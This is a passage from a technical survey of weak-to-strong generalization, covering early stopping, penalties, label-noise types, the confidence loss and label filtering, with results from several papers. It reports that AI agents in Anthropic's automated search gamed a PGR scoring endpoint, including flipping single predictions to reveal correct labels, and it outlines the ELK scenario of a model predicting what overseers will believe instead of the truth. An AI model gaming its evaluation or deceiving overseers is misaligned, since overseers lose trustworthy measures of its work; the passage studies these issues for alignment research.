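Ridge regression fits the labels while penalising large coefficients. With penalty λ, a pattern of strength ψ gets a filter factor of ψ/(ψ + λ), which is close to 1 for strong patterns and close to 0 for weak ones. Stopping training at about time 1/λ filters the patterns similarly, so choosing a penalty is largely equivalent to choosing a stopping time.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out when such a student beats a supervisor that also used ridge regression. The best penalty for the supervisor is the variance of the noise in its training labels times the ratio of inputs to labelled examples. With a noise variance of 0.5, 1,000 inputs and 2,000 examples, it is 0.25. If the supervisor's penalty was at least this large, no choice of penalty makes the student better. If it was smaller, the student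 can make up for it:

- With more weak labels than inputs, any sufficiently small positive penalty works.
- With fewer weak labels than inputs, the penalty must lie between a lower and an upper limit, and in some cases no penalty works.

This differs from the random feature results, in which students improve on optimally trained supervisors, because all the inputs here are equally strong on average. The filter therefore has no early and late patterns to separate. It can only shrink the supervisor's coefficients, which helps if they are too large. Moniri and Hassani also gave the student a weighted penalty that was smaller for the directions important to the task, and the student could then beat even an optimally tuned supervisor. They suggest that good pre-training may have a similar effect.

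### Students with different features

A student can't copy an error that it can't represent. In *Discrepancies Are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) studied linear models in which the supervisor and student have different features and most of the error comes from noise in the supervisor's training data. As Oliveira and Paquette summarise the result, the student inherits the supervisor's noise along directions that both can represent. Along directions that only the supervisor can represent, the noise shrinks by a factor equal to the dimension of the student's feature space divided by the number of weak labels. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 labels, 1% of that noise remains. These errors act like random scatter in the labels and average out, so more weak labels help, which is the opposite of what happens when the student can represent every error.

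*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives an example in which the student fits the weak labels almost perfectly and still does much better than the supervisor on new questions. The supervisor gets a noisy version of the correct answer, while the student gets the correct answer itself and many random features unrelated to the supervisor's noise. The student uses the random features to memorise the supervisor's errors on the training examples, but these features have almost no effect on new questions. When the supervisor's error is 0.4, the student's is 0.4 squared, or 0.16. The arithmetic is the same as in the random feature network, because the supervisor's answers contain 0.6 of the target plus other material, and the student keeps only the 0.6. Here the mismatch in features removes the rest, so no one has to choose a stopping time.

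### Supervisors close to chance

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) presents a result that seems to conflict with the quadratic limit. The supervisor answers yes-or-no questions with close to 50% accuracy. The student is capable of imitating it perfectly and trains until it fits every weak label. Under suitable conditions, the student's accuracy still approaches 100% as the problem grows.

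The student has an advantage over its supervisor because its features put more weight on the direction that determines the correct answer. It also has far more features than weak labels. The theorem requires enough labels for the faint signal to add up, but it also sets an upper limit on their number. Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating its supervisor once weak labels greatly outnumber features.

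The two results are compatible because the quadratic limit concerns squared error, whereas this theorem concerns the number of wrong decisions. The earlier supervisor with a squared error of 0.98 gave answers containing 0.02 of the target plus a jumble. If the target and the jumble are both Gaussian, the sign of the supervisor's answer is right about 54.5% of the time. A student that removed the whole jumble would output 0.02 times the target. Its squared error would still be 0.96, but the sign of its answer would always be right. The quadratic limit therefore has little bearing on yes-or-no questions, for which researchers usually calculate PGR from accuracy.

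### Which assumption decides

Whether early stopping is essential depends on what else prevents the student from copying its supervisor:

| Account | Can the student represent the supervisor's errors? | Weak labels | What prevents copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medvedev and colleagues; Oliveira and Paquette | Yes | Unlimited | Stopping early |
| *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* | Yes, if it has enough features | Limited | Too few labels or too few features |
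| *From Linear to Nonlinear* | Yes | Scarce or plentiful | Benign overfitting if scarce, stopping early if plentiful |
| Moniri and Hassani | Yes | Limited | A penalty |
| Dong and colleagues | Only in part | Limited, but more are better | Missing features |
| Wu and Sahai | Yes | Fewer than the features | Better features and benign overfitting |

The case for stopping is therefore strongest when weak labels are plentiful and the student can represent the supervisor's mistakes. A supervising model can produce as many labels as anyone wants to pay for. A much more capable student can probably represent most of the supervisor's mistakes, though nobody knows how closely the features of two real models match. So stopping will probably matter for models like today's. But nearly all of these proofs keep the student's features fixed, and Moniri and Hassani point out that students in the OpenAI experiments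 gained substantially more when training could change their features.

Several of the alternatives also replace one unknown setting with another. An overseer who limits the number of labels must pick the right number, and one who uses a penalty must pick the right penalty. Only the accounts based on different features describe an improvement that needs no such choice, but the overseer must still hope that the features differ in the right way.

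### What the best stopping time depends on

For a single-pattern target, Oliveira and Paquette give a stopping time that achieves the quadratic improvement:

$$T = \frac{\log m + \log(1/L)}{\psi},$$

where *m* is the supervisor's number of features, *L* its error and ψ the strength of the target pattern. With 10⁵ features and an error of 10⁻³, the numerator is about 18.4. If an overseer misjudges the error by a factor of ten, *T* changes by only an eighth. If the overseer takes a degree-2 target for a degree-4 one in 10 dimensions, *T* becomes about a hundred times too long. Which patterns the target contains therefore matters far more than how often the supervisor is wrong, and this is exactly what an overseer who lacks the ground truth can't look up.

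In the model with noisy supervisors, the stopping point also depends on how many patterns the task involves. Minimising Wu and colleagues' bound gives the number of patterns the student should learn before it stops. If the strengths of both models' patterns decline like 1/*i*² and the supervisor trained on 10,000 examples, the student should learn about 16 patterns for a task that involves 10, and about 28 for a task that involves 20, ignoring constants and logarithms.

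The discrepancy principle is meant to avoid this by tracking the residual, which stays high until the student has learned the target. In the earlier example, the supervisor's error was 0.1 and the student's best error was 0.0106. If the overseer knows the supervisor's error exactly, the rule stops training when the student's mean squared disagreement with the supervisor falls to 0.1. This happens at about time 2, when the student's error is 0.047, less than half the supervisor's error but more than four times the minimum. If the overseer believes the supervisor's error is 0.05, the rule stops training at about time 29, when the student's error is only 0.016. If the overseer believes it is 0.2, the rule stops training at about time 1, when the student's error is 0.19, nearly twice the supervisor's. As with the errors in the answers in the two-component example, overstating the noise does more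 harm than understating it.

These theorems show that good stopping times exist but do not show how to find one. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* calls its own stopping time oracle-based and not ready for practical use. It adds that stopping rules based on the data are best understood for regression, where training minimises the same error that one wants to reduce. Classifiers usually train on a substitute for the error rate, and that substitute and the error rate may not reach their minimums at the same time.

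## What the training curves of strong models show

Only experiments can show whether real language models get worse late in training, as the simple networks in the theory do. Burns and colleagues made the first such measurement. They fine-tuned pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest, and scored students against ground truth during training. The three kinds of task had different schedules:

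| Task | Length of training | Early stopping in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | 2 epochs | On held-out weak labels |
| Chess puzzles | 5 epochs | None |
| ChatGPT preference data | 1 epoch | None |

On the preference data, the student is a reward model that scores each answer, and it is right when it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. These data provide the cleanest test for a decline, because the student sees each comparison only once and has little opportunity to memorise it.

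The student's accuracy usually rose throughout training when the student was only somewhat larger than its supervisor. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first but began to fall well before the end of the epoch.

Burns and colleagues also worked out how much a student would gain by stopping at the oracle time. In PGR points, each a hundredth of the performance gap, the typical gains were:

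| | Over the end of training | Over stopping on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | about 5 | – |
| Language tasks | about 15 | about 10 |

Five PGR points matter on the preference data, where students usually recovered only about 10. On the language tasks, 15 PGR points are worth 3 percentage points of accuracy if the supervisor and the ceiling are 20 percentage points apart. Using weak labels to decide when to stop captured about a third of that gain.

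These gains are probably a little too high. Suppose a student's true accuracy stays at 70%, and someone tests ten checkpoints on 1,000 fresh questions each. The best of the ten will score about 72.2% on average, just by luck. With a 20-point gap, that would look like a gain of 11 PGR points from stopping early. Burns and colleagues thought their best scores might be slightly overstated for this reason, though the effect is smaller when every checkpoint is tested on the same questions. The shape of the curves is therefore better evidence of a decline than the size of the gain.

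The GPT-4 models used as students had seen chess games in pre-training, so they could solve some chess puzzles before any fine-tuning. After five epochs of training on moves from a much weaker supervisor, some large students solved fewer puzzles than they had before fine-tuning.

### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors, even though they had more capacity to copy them. The difference between larger and smaller students was especially clear on questions the supervisor got wrong. This held on all three kinds of task, including chess and the preference data, where they did not stop the runs early.

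The agreement data compare students of different sizes, while the curves follow one student over time. Both can therefore be true, although they seem to conflict because the students that get worse in the curves are the ones much larger than their supervisors. An example with invented numbers shows how. The supervisor again gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right.

| | Small student, midway | Small student, late | Large student, midway | Large student, late |
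|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees where the supervisor is right (of 60) | 52 | 57 | 54 | 57 |
| Agrees where the supervisor is wrong (of 40) | 34 | 35 | 20 | 28 |
| Accuracy | 58% | 62% | 74% | 69% |

Late in training, the large student copies 28 of its supervisor's mistakes and the small one copies 35. The large student still loses 5 points of accuracy, because midway through training it was copying only 20. The small student has little accuracy to lose, since it never becomes much more accurate than its supervisor.

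Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models find it hard to fit the errors of smaller models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. In terms of the spectral filter, pre-training may have made the correct answer a strong pattern for a large student and the supervisor's errors a weak one. The large student would then learn the errors more slowly than a small student, but would still learn some before training ended. This account is plausible but hard to check against the published data, because they plotted agreement against the student's size rather than the training step.

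If this is right, the comparison between large and small students might change with more data or longer training. It might also depend on the kind of errors in the labels, since students performed better when the simulated errors were harder to imitate.

Some other results fit the filter picture less well. In linear models, a penalty on large weights has much the same effect as early stopping, so it should have captured some of the 15 points. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, which is a penalty of this kind, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Neither gave a significant improvement. When they added random noise to the weak labels, students imitated the labels less closely, especially early in training, but were no better in the end. These experiments were preliminary and not thoroughly tuned, so they are weak evidence against penalties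 in general.

### The confidence loss

The method that worked best on the language tasks, the auxiliary confidence loss, lets the student disagree with its supervisor when it is confident. Ordinary training pulls the student's prediction towards the weak label. The confidence loss pulls it towards a mixture:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat s$$

Here *w* is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, and *ŝ* is the student's current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first 20% of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The rounding cutoff adjusts so that half of the predictions in each batch round to 1, because about half the answers in the datasets are yes.

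Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1:

| | Target for the student |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.2 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 0.8 |

With α = 0.75, the target equals the student's own prediction, so training on this example no longer changes that prediction. Even if the supervisor were certain that the answer was no, the target would be 0.75. Once α is this high, a weak label can't reverse a student's answer on its own, although the answer may still change as the student learns from other examples.

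This probably explains why the confidence loss reduces the need for a good stopping time. In ordinary training, a student that fits its labels perfectly becomes a copy of its supervisor, but the confidence loss can let it keep answers it had already reached when α rose. The first fifth of training works a bit like a run with early stopping, because the student learns the task from the weak labels before its own answers start to count toward the loss. However, the confidence loss can also lock in the student's confident mistakes.

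The confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It also made students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a few cases, the student agreed with the ground truth more often than with its supervisor.

Without the confidence loss, when the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping at the best step added 15 PGR points over stopping at the step chosen using weak labels. With the confidence loss, it added only about 5, so weak labels still did not quite identify the best step. (The 15-point gain over the end of training across all language tasks is a separate comparison.)

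The loss has its own settings to choose. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and they checked results against ground truth many times during development. Small students also did slightly worse with the loss than with ordinary training.

Later results are mixed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 21 informative language datasets. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at roughly these model sizes.

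Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the loss on reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, with supervisors of 1 to 2 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. They tried twelve combinations of models and training data. On test data from the same source, the loss increased the student's lead over its supervisor in six combinations and reduced it in the other six.

### Later evidence on when students get worse

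Le and colleagues also tested early stopping directly, in one setting. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and they used validation data from the same dataset to decide when to stop. They measured the student's lead over its supervisor on that dataset and on two others:

| | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
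|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Penalty on changed representations | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

The figures are percentage points of accuracy. On HelpSteer3, the supervisor and the ceiling were only about 5.3 points apart, so early stopping raised PGR from 0.32 to about 0.47. Early stopping helped even more on the other two datasets, which suggests that late training had overfit the student to its training data. Whether an overseer could get the same benefit depends on who labels the validation data.

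The penalty in the last row is Le and colleagues' own method. It keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model, and in this setting it beat early stopping on all three datasets.

EleutherAI used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training its students, so its main results show that the students outperformed their supervisors but not whether more training would have made them worse. A hint comes from another experiment, in which the team used a trained student to relabel the data it had been trained on, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. If the first student was better than the supervisor, a copy that imitated the new labels perfectly should have done at least as well as that student, and one that overfitted less should have done better. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. Perhaps students of this size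 had little more to gain, or the new labels preserved mistakes the first student had already learned.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* found a decline when weak labels were plentiful, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found essentially none in large image networks with random wrong labels. Neither paper studied pretrained language models.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) has unusually detailed curves for language models, covering 154 pre-training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. At each checkpoint, the paper trained a new student on weak labels for one epoch, to limit overfitting, and measured its final accuracy. The curves therefore show how much pre-training a student needs, not when to stop training it on weak labels. Training also updated only a linear layer on top of a frozen model, which probably limited how many errors the students could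 copy.

A model's validation loss can rise without the model getting worse at its task. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that in ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, with no weak supervisor, the validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs. By eight epochs it had risen by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks, while the judged quality of the answers had stayed the same or improved.

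Overconfidence can make a model's loss rise a lot without any increase in the number of mistakes. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.4. The loss on that example is 0.92. If the probability falls to 0.01, the loss rises to 4.6, but the answer still counts as one mistake. An overseer who watches the loss may therefore stop training too early, even with perfectly labelled validation data.

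That experiment also used a separate run for each number of epochs, with the learning rate falling to its final value in every run. In the middle of a long run, the learning rate is usually still high and the model hasn't settled, so a checkpoint taken there may be less accurate than the final model from a shorter run. If so, the peak in a training curve somewhat underestimates the accuracy a well-timed run can reach.

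### Changing the labels instead of the stopping time

Another approach is to remove or replace the labels that do the damage. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, did this for mathematical word problems in two stages:

1. The supervisor answers each question ten times. Its most common answer becomes the label, and the student trains only on questions where this answer came up often enough, for example at least seven times.
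2. The trained student answers the discarded questions in the same way. Its consistent answers join the training set, and the original strong model trains again from the beginning on both sets.

On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the results were as follows, with PGR in brackets:

| Supervisor and student | All weak labels | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 75.2% (0.07) | 80.3% (0.99) | 81.5% (1.21) |
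| Deepseek 7B and 67B | 62.4% (0.51) | 71.1% (0.83) | 72.9% (0.90) |

The PGR of 1.21 reflects only a small gain over the ceiling. By these figures, the Llama supervisor and the ceiling were about 5.6 percentage points apart, so the student ended up 1.1 points above the ceiling, or about one standard error with 1,319 test questions.

Shi and colleagues attribute the poor results with unfiltered labels to overfitting. However, they compare only final scores after a fixed two epochs, which can't show whether the student did better earlier in training. Wrong labels may have held it back from the beginning, in which case stopping earlier would not have helped.

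Filtering can also go too far. On MATH, a set of harder problems, raising the threshold reduced the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale and cut the share on counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. The labels became more accurate, but beyond a certain point the student got worse because it saw too few hard questions. The best threshold varied between tasks, and Shi and colleagues leave open how to choose it automatically. An overseer without ground truth would therefore have much the same problem choosing a threshold as choosing when to stop training.

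Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use weak labels only where the student seems not to know the answer. They train a classifier to predict whether the student can answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, slightly adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With a student of 14 billion parameters, the PGRs were:

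| Supervisor | Dataset | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Selective training did best in all six cases, though more than half of the gap remained in four of them. It protects the student's existing knowledge question by question, whereas a stopping time applies to every question. The classifier has to learn from correct answers, but these can come from a different dataset. For SciQ and BoolQ, three different sources gave similar results. That would help an overseer who has correct answers for some easier or better-studied task, provided the classifier still works on the task that matters.

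Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, look inside the supervisor instead. They train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its label is correct, and then keep only the labels with the highest scores. This network also needs correct answers from a related dataset, and it worked less well when the format of the task changed. Averaged over five multiple-choice benchmarks, accuracy was:

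| | Qwen3, 0.6B supervising 14B | OLMo2, 1B supervising 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 52.6% | 43.1% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Student, random weak labels | 86.0% | 74.7% |
| Student, trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 80.9% |
| Student, ground truth | 87.0% | 81.2% |

The students were far better than their supervisors before training. The Qwen student would have had a PGR of 0.78 without seeing any weak labels. A high PGR can therefore mean that a student started well, and by itself is little evidence of how much the student learned from the weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring only the improvement over the untrained student. By that measure, random weak labels gave the OLMo2 student 12% of the benefit of ground truth, and trusted ones gave it 96%.

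EleutherAI generally got worse results with filtering than without it. Its team removed about a tenth of the weak labels, choosing those that disagreed most with simple classifiers trained on the student's activations. These classifiers had learned only from the weak labels, whereas the successful filters of Lang and colleagues and Uzunoğlu and colleagues had access to some correct answers.

### Anthropic's automated search

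*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes Anthropic's experiment in which copies of Claude Opus 4.6 raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base on human preferences between chat answers. Two of the researchers tuned four existing methods, and their best result was the 0.23. The Claude agents worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

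The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for a PGR score as often as they liked, so ground truth guided the search throughout. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label for that question. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was about ten for the entire search.

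Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, though not the one that scored 0.97:

| PGR | Method |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | Look for a signal of truth in the student's activations, favour weak labels that agree with it, then reward the student for consistent answers when the two options swap places |
| 0.78 | Estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, and train on corrected labels |
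| 0.75 | Train on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's own representations |
| 0.68 | Train for two epochs on the supervisor's most confident labels, then for three on all of them at half the learning rate |
| 0.62 | Measure how much the loss on each example falls in a trial run, and soften the labels where it falls least |

None of the five uses a stopping rule, but the last two use the order in which a student learns. One trains the student on reliable labels first and takes smaller steps once doubtful ones are added. The other treats examples on which the student makes little progress as probable noise. Both have fixed training lengths, but the agents could adjust any setting and resubmit, so ground truth may also have influenced those lengths.

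The top-scoring method also worked on mathematics and coding problems after some retuning. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's initial answers were much less reliable.

The method that had scored 0.78 produced an insignificant gain of half a point when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. It relies on the student's initial preferences to correct the supervisor's labels, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they had asked it to choose between two answers without reasoning first.

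## Errors that no stopping time removes

Early stopping can protect a student only from errors it learns after the truth. If it learns an error before the truth or along with it, any stopping time late enough for it to learn the truth is also late enough for it to learn the error. The supervisor's error rate tells us little about how much of this error there is. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's squared error is 3 if it cannot represent the direction that contains most of the supervisors' error, and 6 if it can.

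### Scattered, input-dependent and systematic errors

Even a supervisor's consistent mistakes act like random noise for a student whose features cannot represent them, so the same error can be random for one student and predictable for another.

A definition therefore has to mention the student. Take all the questions that share a correct answer and that the student's features cannot tell apart, and let *p* be the share of them that the supervisor labels wrongly. With two possible answers, the cases are:

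| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | *p* depends only on the correct answer and is below one half | A labeller clicks the wrong button on one photo in ten, whatever the photo shows |
| Input-dependent | *p* also varies with the features but stays below one half | A labeller mistakes deer for horses in 30% of blurred photos and 2% of sharp ones |
| Systematic | *p* is above one half for some group of questions | A labeller calls every deer without antlers a horse |

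When there are more than two possible answers, a student with enough labels can average out scattered and input-dependent errors as long as the correct answer remains the most common label in every group. If an error is systematic, more labels only make it easier to learn.

Researchers who study label noise classify errors slightly differently. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, call errors class-dependent if their probability depends only on the correct answer, and instance-dependent if it also depends on the particular example. Class-dependent errors are usually scattered, but not when they outnumber the correct labels. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, replaced every label in a set of handwritten digits with a randomly chosen wrong digit. Networks trained on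 these labels recognised only 0.5% of new digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, because they had learned which label never appeared with each digit.

### When the error lies in an early pattern

As in the random feature networks, the student's error in a pattern that contains an amount *f* of the truth and an amount *h* of the supervisor's error is

$$gh-(1-g)f,$$

where *g* is the fraction of the pattern that the student has learned so far, which training raises from 0 to 1. If the pattern contains no truth, the error is just *gh*, and it is best not to learn the pattern at all.

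Suppose the pattern contains both, and *h* has the opposite sign to *f* but is smaller in magnitude. The size of the error is then (1 − *g*)|*f*| + *g*|*h*|, which falls throughout training from |*f*| to |*h*|, so stopping early leaves a larger error.

In the two-component example, the noise was (0, 0.1), entirely in the component that the method learns slowly. If the noise is the same size but lies in the fast component, as (−0.1, 0), the true solution is still (1, 0) and the data are (0.9, 0). The second component then stays at zero, and the first is 0.9(1 − 0.5^*k*) after *k* steps.

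| Step | First component | Error | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.156 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 0.886 | 0.114 | 0.014 |
| 30 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.000 |

The error falls steadily to 0.1. Given the correct noise level and a safety factor of 1.1, the discrepancy principle stops at step 4, where the error is 0.156. Stopping there leaves a higher error than continuing to train would, and no stopping time gets the error below 0.1. This is consistent with the rule's guarantee, which only bounds the error to within a constant factor of the best possible.

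The same data could also have come from a true solution of (0.8, 0) and noise of (0.1, 0). The error at step 4 would then be 0.044, compared with 0.1 after full training. Stopping early shrinks the answer, which partly cancels the error when noise makes the answer too large and adds to it when noise makes the answer too small.

The random feature supervisors discussed earlier err in the unfavourable direction because they reproduce the target too weakly. In the extreme case, part of the target is beyond the supervisor's capacity, and the error cancels that part of the signal completely.

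A pretrained student complicates this slightly, because it starts from its own answers instead of from zero. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, analysed a linear version. They distinguish a noisy supervisor, whose labels contain extra random error, from a biased one, whose labels follow the wrong function. A penalty of strength η keeps the student near its starting point and represents, among other things, training for only a few epochs. If *a* is the biased supervisor's squared error and *b* is that of the pretrained model, the student's expected squared error is at least

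$$\frac{a+\eta^2 b}{(1+\eta)^2}\;\ge\;\frac{ab}{a+b}.$$

The right-hand side is the bound's value at the best possible η. For *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 it is 0.8, so the student can remove at most a fifth of the supervisor's error, however many weak labels it gets. Training moves the student from one wrong function towards another, and the path between them need not pass through the correct function. If the supervisor's errors are instead random noise, they average out and the student needs no penalty, although it needs more labels than it would if the labels were correct.

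Somerstep and colleagues' remedy is to change the labels. They show the strong model some weakly labelled examples, have it answer the remaining questions, and train it on those answers.

### Random errors usually come late

There is good evidence that networks trained on randomly flipped labels learn the correct pattern before they fit the errors. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports simulations in which the signal shared by all examples dominated the first stage of training, before the network had memorised much of the noise in individual examples.

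The classical theory makes accurate predictions for a language model when the errors are scattered. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, gave a model a hidden preference, for example for cats, by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. The model then wrote sequences of numbers, and a student tried to recover the vector from them. Each number is a random draw from the model's probabilities, so it works like a label with scattered error. A student that saw the full probabilities instead, and so had no such error, recovered 99% of the vector in the directions that affected the text most and 77% in those that affected it least, after 10,000 steps on 500 sequences. With the sampled text, further training also amplified the noise in the directions that affected the text least, so there was a best time to stop. That time came later with more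 data, as the theory predicts.

But networks do not always learn correct labels before random errors. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained on the whole dataset at every step learned modular arithmetic from partly wrong labels. In the first epochs, they fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones with each of three optimisers. A three-layer network did the same on handwritten digits. The difference in speed was modest, and fine-tuning normally uses small batches, so students may well behave differently.

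The type of label error matters too. Baygorrea and Gomes tested a rule that stops training when a measure of the network's predictions peaks. The measure is low both when the network assigns equal probability to all answers and when it puts all the probability on one. When wrong labels were spread evenly over the other classes, the rule did about as well as established ones at noise rates up to 40%. When every wrong label was instead the next class in the list, the peak came within two epochs and the rule did worse than those it was compared with, even though the correct label was still the most common one in every class.

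### Simulated supervisors with the same accuracy

Burns and colleagues tested how much the type of error matters to a student. They extracted internal features from a mid-sized GPT-4-family model for SciQ, a set of science questions. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that used only some of the features. The student could use more of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 correct labels and then labelled 13,000 other questions.

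The students barely improved on these supervisors. On test questions they agreed with their supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so they had learned its mistakes. Burns and colleagues then flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisors'. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels.

A third version combined the two by adding random flips to the answers of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

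For a more realistic test, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned language models on several datasets and varied which labels were wrong while holding the error rate fixed. The students' agreement with the labels during training differed by type of error:

| Questions with wrong labels | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | Often improved throughout |
| Those a small model got wrong | Often improved at first, then began to copy the errors |
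| The longest ones | Began to copy the errors much sooner |

Stopping early clearly helps only with the small model's errors. Random errors often did no late damage that stopping could have prevented. Errors on the longest questions follow such a simple rule that the student learned them almost at once, leaving little time to stop. These experiments were preliminary and the curves cover three datasets, but the order fits the filter account well.

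Burns and colleagues also made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every question before asking for the student's own answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, though that average varied a lot. The students were the same pretrained models as before, so they presumably still had the knowledge to answer correctly, but copying the supervisor's answer was an easier way to match the labels.

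### Human mistakes

Human labellers make more harmful mistakes than random flips, at least on small photos. Wei and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes such as deer, horse and truck. Three workers labelled each image. For comparison, the researchers created random errors that confused each pair of classes exactly as often as the workers had. They then trained the same type of network on both sets of labels:

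| Human labels used | Share wrong | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per image | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

With correct labels, the network reached 92.9% accuracy. When 9% of the labels were wrong, random errors lowered its accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, while human errors lowered it by 5.2. The network also fitted the human errors more readily during training.

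To find out why, Wei and colleagues divided the images of each class into five clusters by appearance. The workers' mistakes differed between clusters far more than random errors would, so they depended on what the image looked like. The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. There, human errors in 40% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points more than random errors did. Some training methods designed for noisy labels also removed most of the gap on CIFAR-10.

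Input-dependent errors need not be systematic. To test whether they are, one can leave an image out of training and check whether the network still predicts its wrong label. If it does, it must have learned the mistake from other images. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (Lim, Larson and Leach, 2024) ran this test with 1,500 networks, each trained without a random 30% of the labels under study. When an image was left out, the networks predicted its wrong label noticeably more often if the label was a human error than if it was a random one. The networks never learned many of the random wrong labels, even when the images were in the training set.

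The human errors that passed this test formed tight clusters of similar images. One cluster consisted of deer that workers had labelled as horses, though some of these animals look like moose, so the official label may be wrong too. Lim and colleagues then created artificial errors in such clusters and compared them with errors on borderline images, which are hard to assign to either class. At an error rate of 35% on CIFAR-10, the clustered errors reduced accuracy by 4.5 to 9 points more than the borderline errors did, depending on the training method. Borderline errors also depend on the input, but many similar images still have correct labels, whereas almost every image in a cluster has the same wrong label.

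### Predicting the overseer's judgement

The most worrying systematic error would be a student that learns to predict what its overseer will believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show if it takes certain actions. Some actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with a camera, without changing the picture. The system's internal calculations would reflect the theft, but a person watching the video would not notice it.

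To get at this knowledge, developers could train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases that people understand and hope that it also answers correctly in cases that they don't. At least two very different reporters would do well in training:

- The direct translator works out from the system's internal state what is really happening and puts it in human terms.
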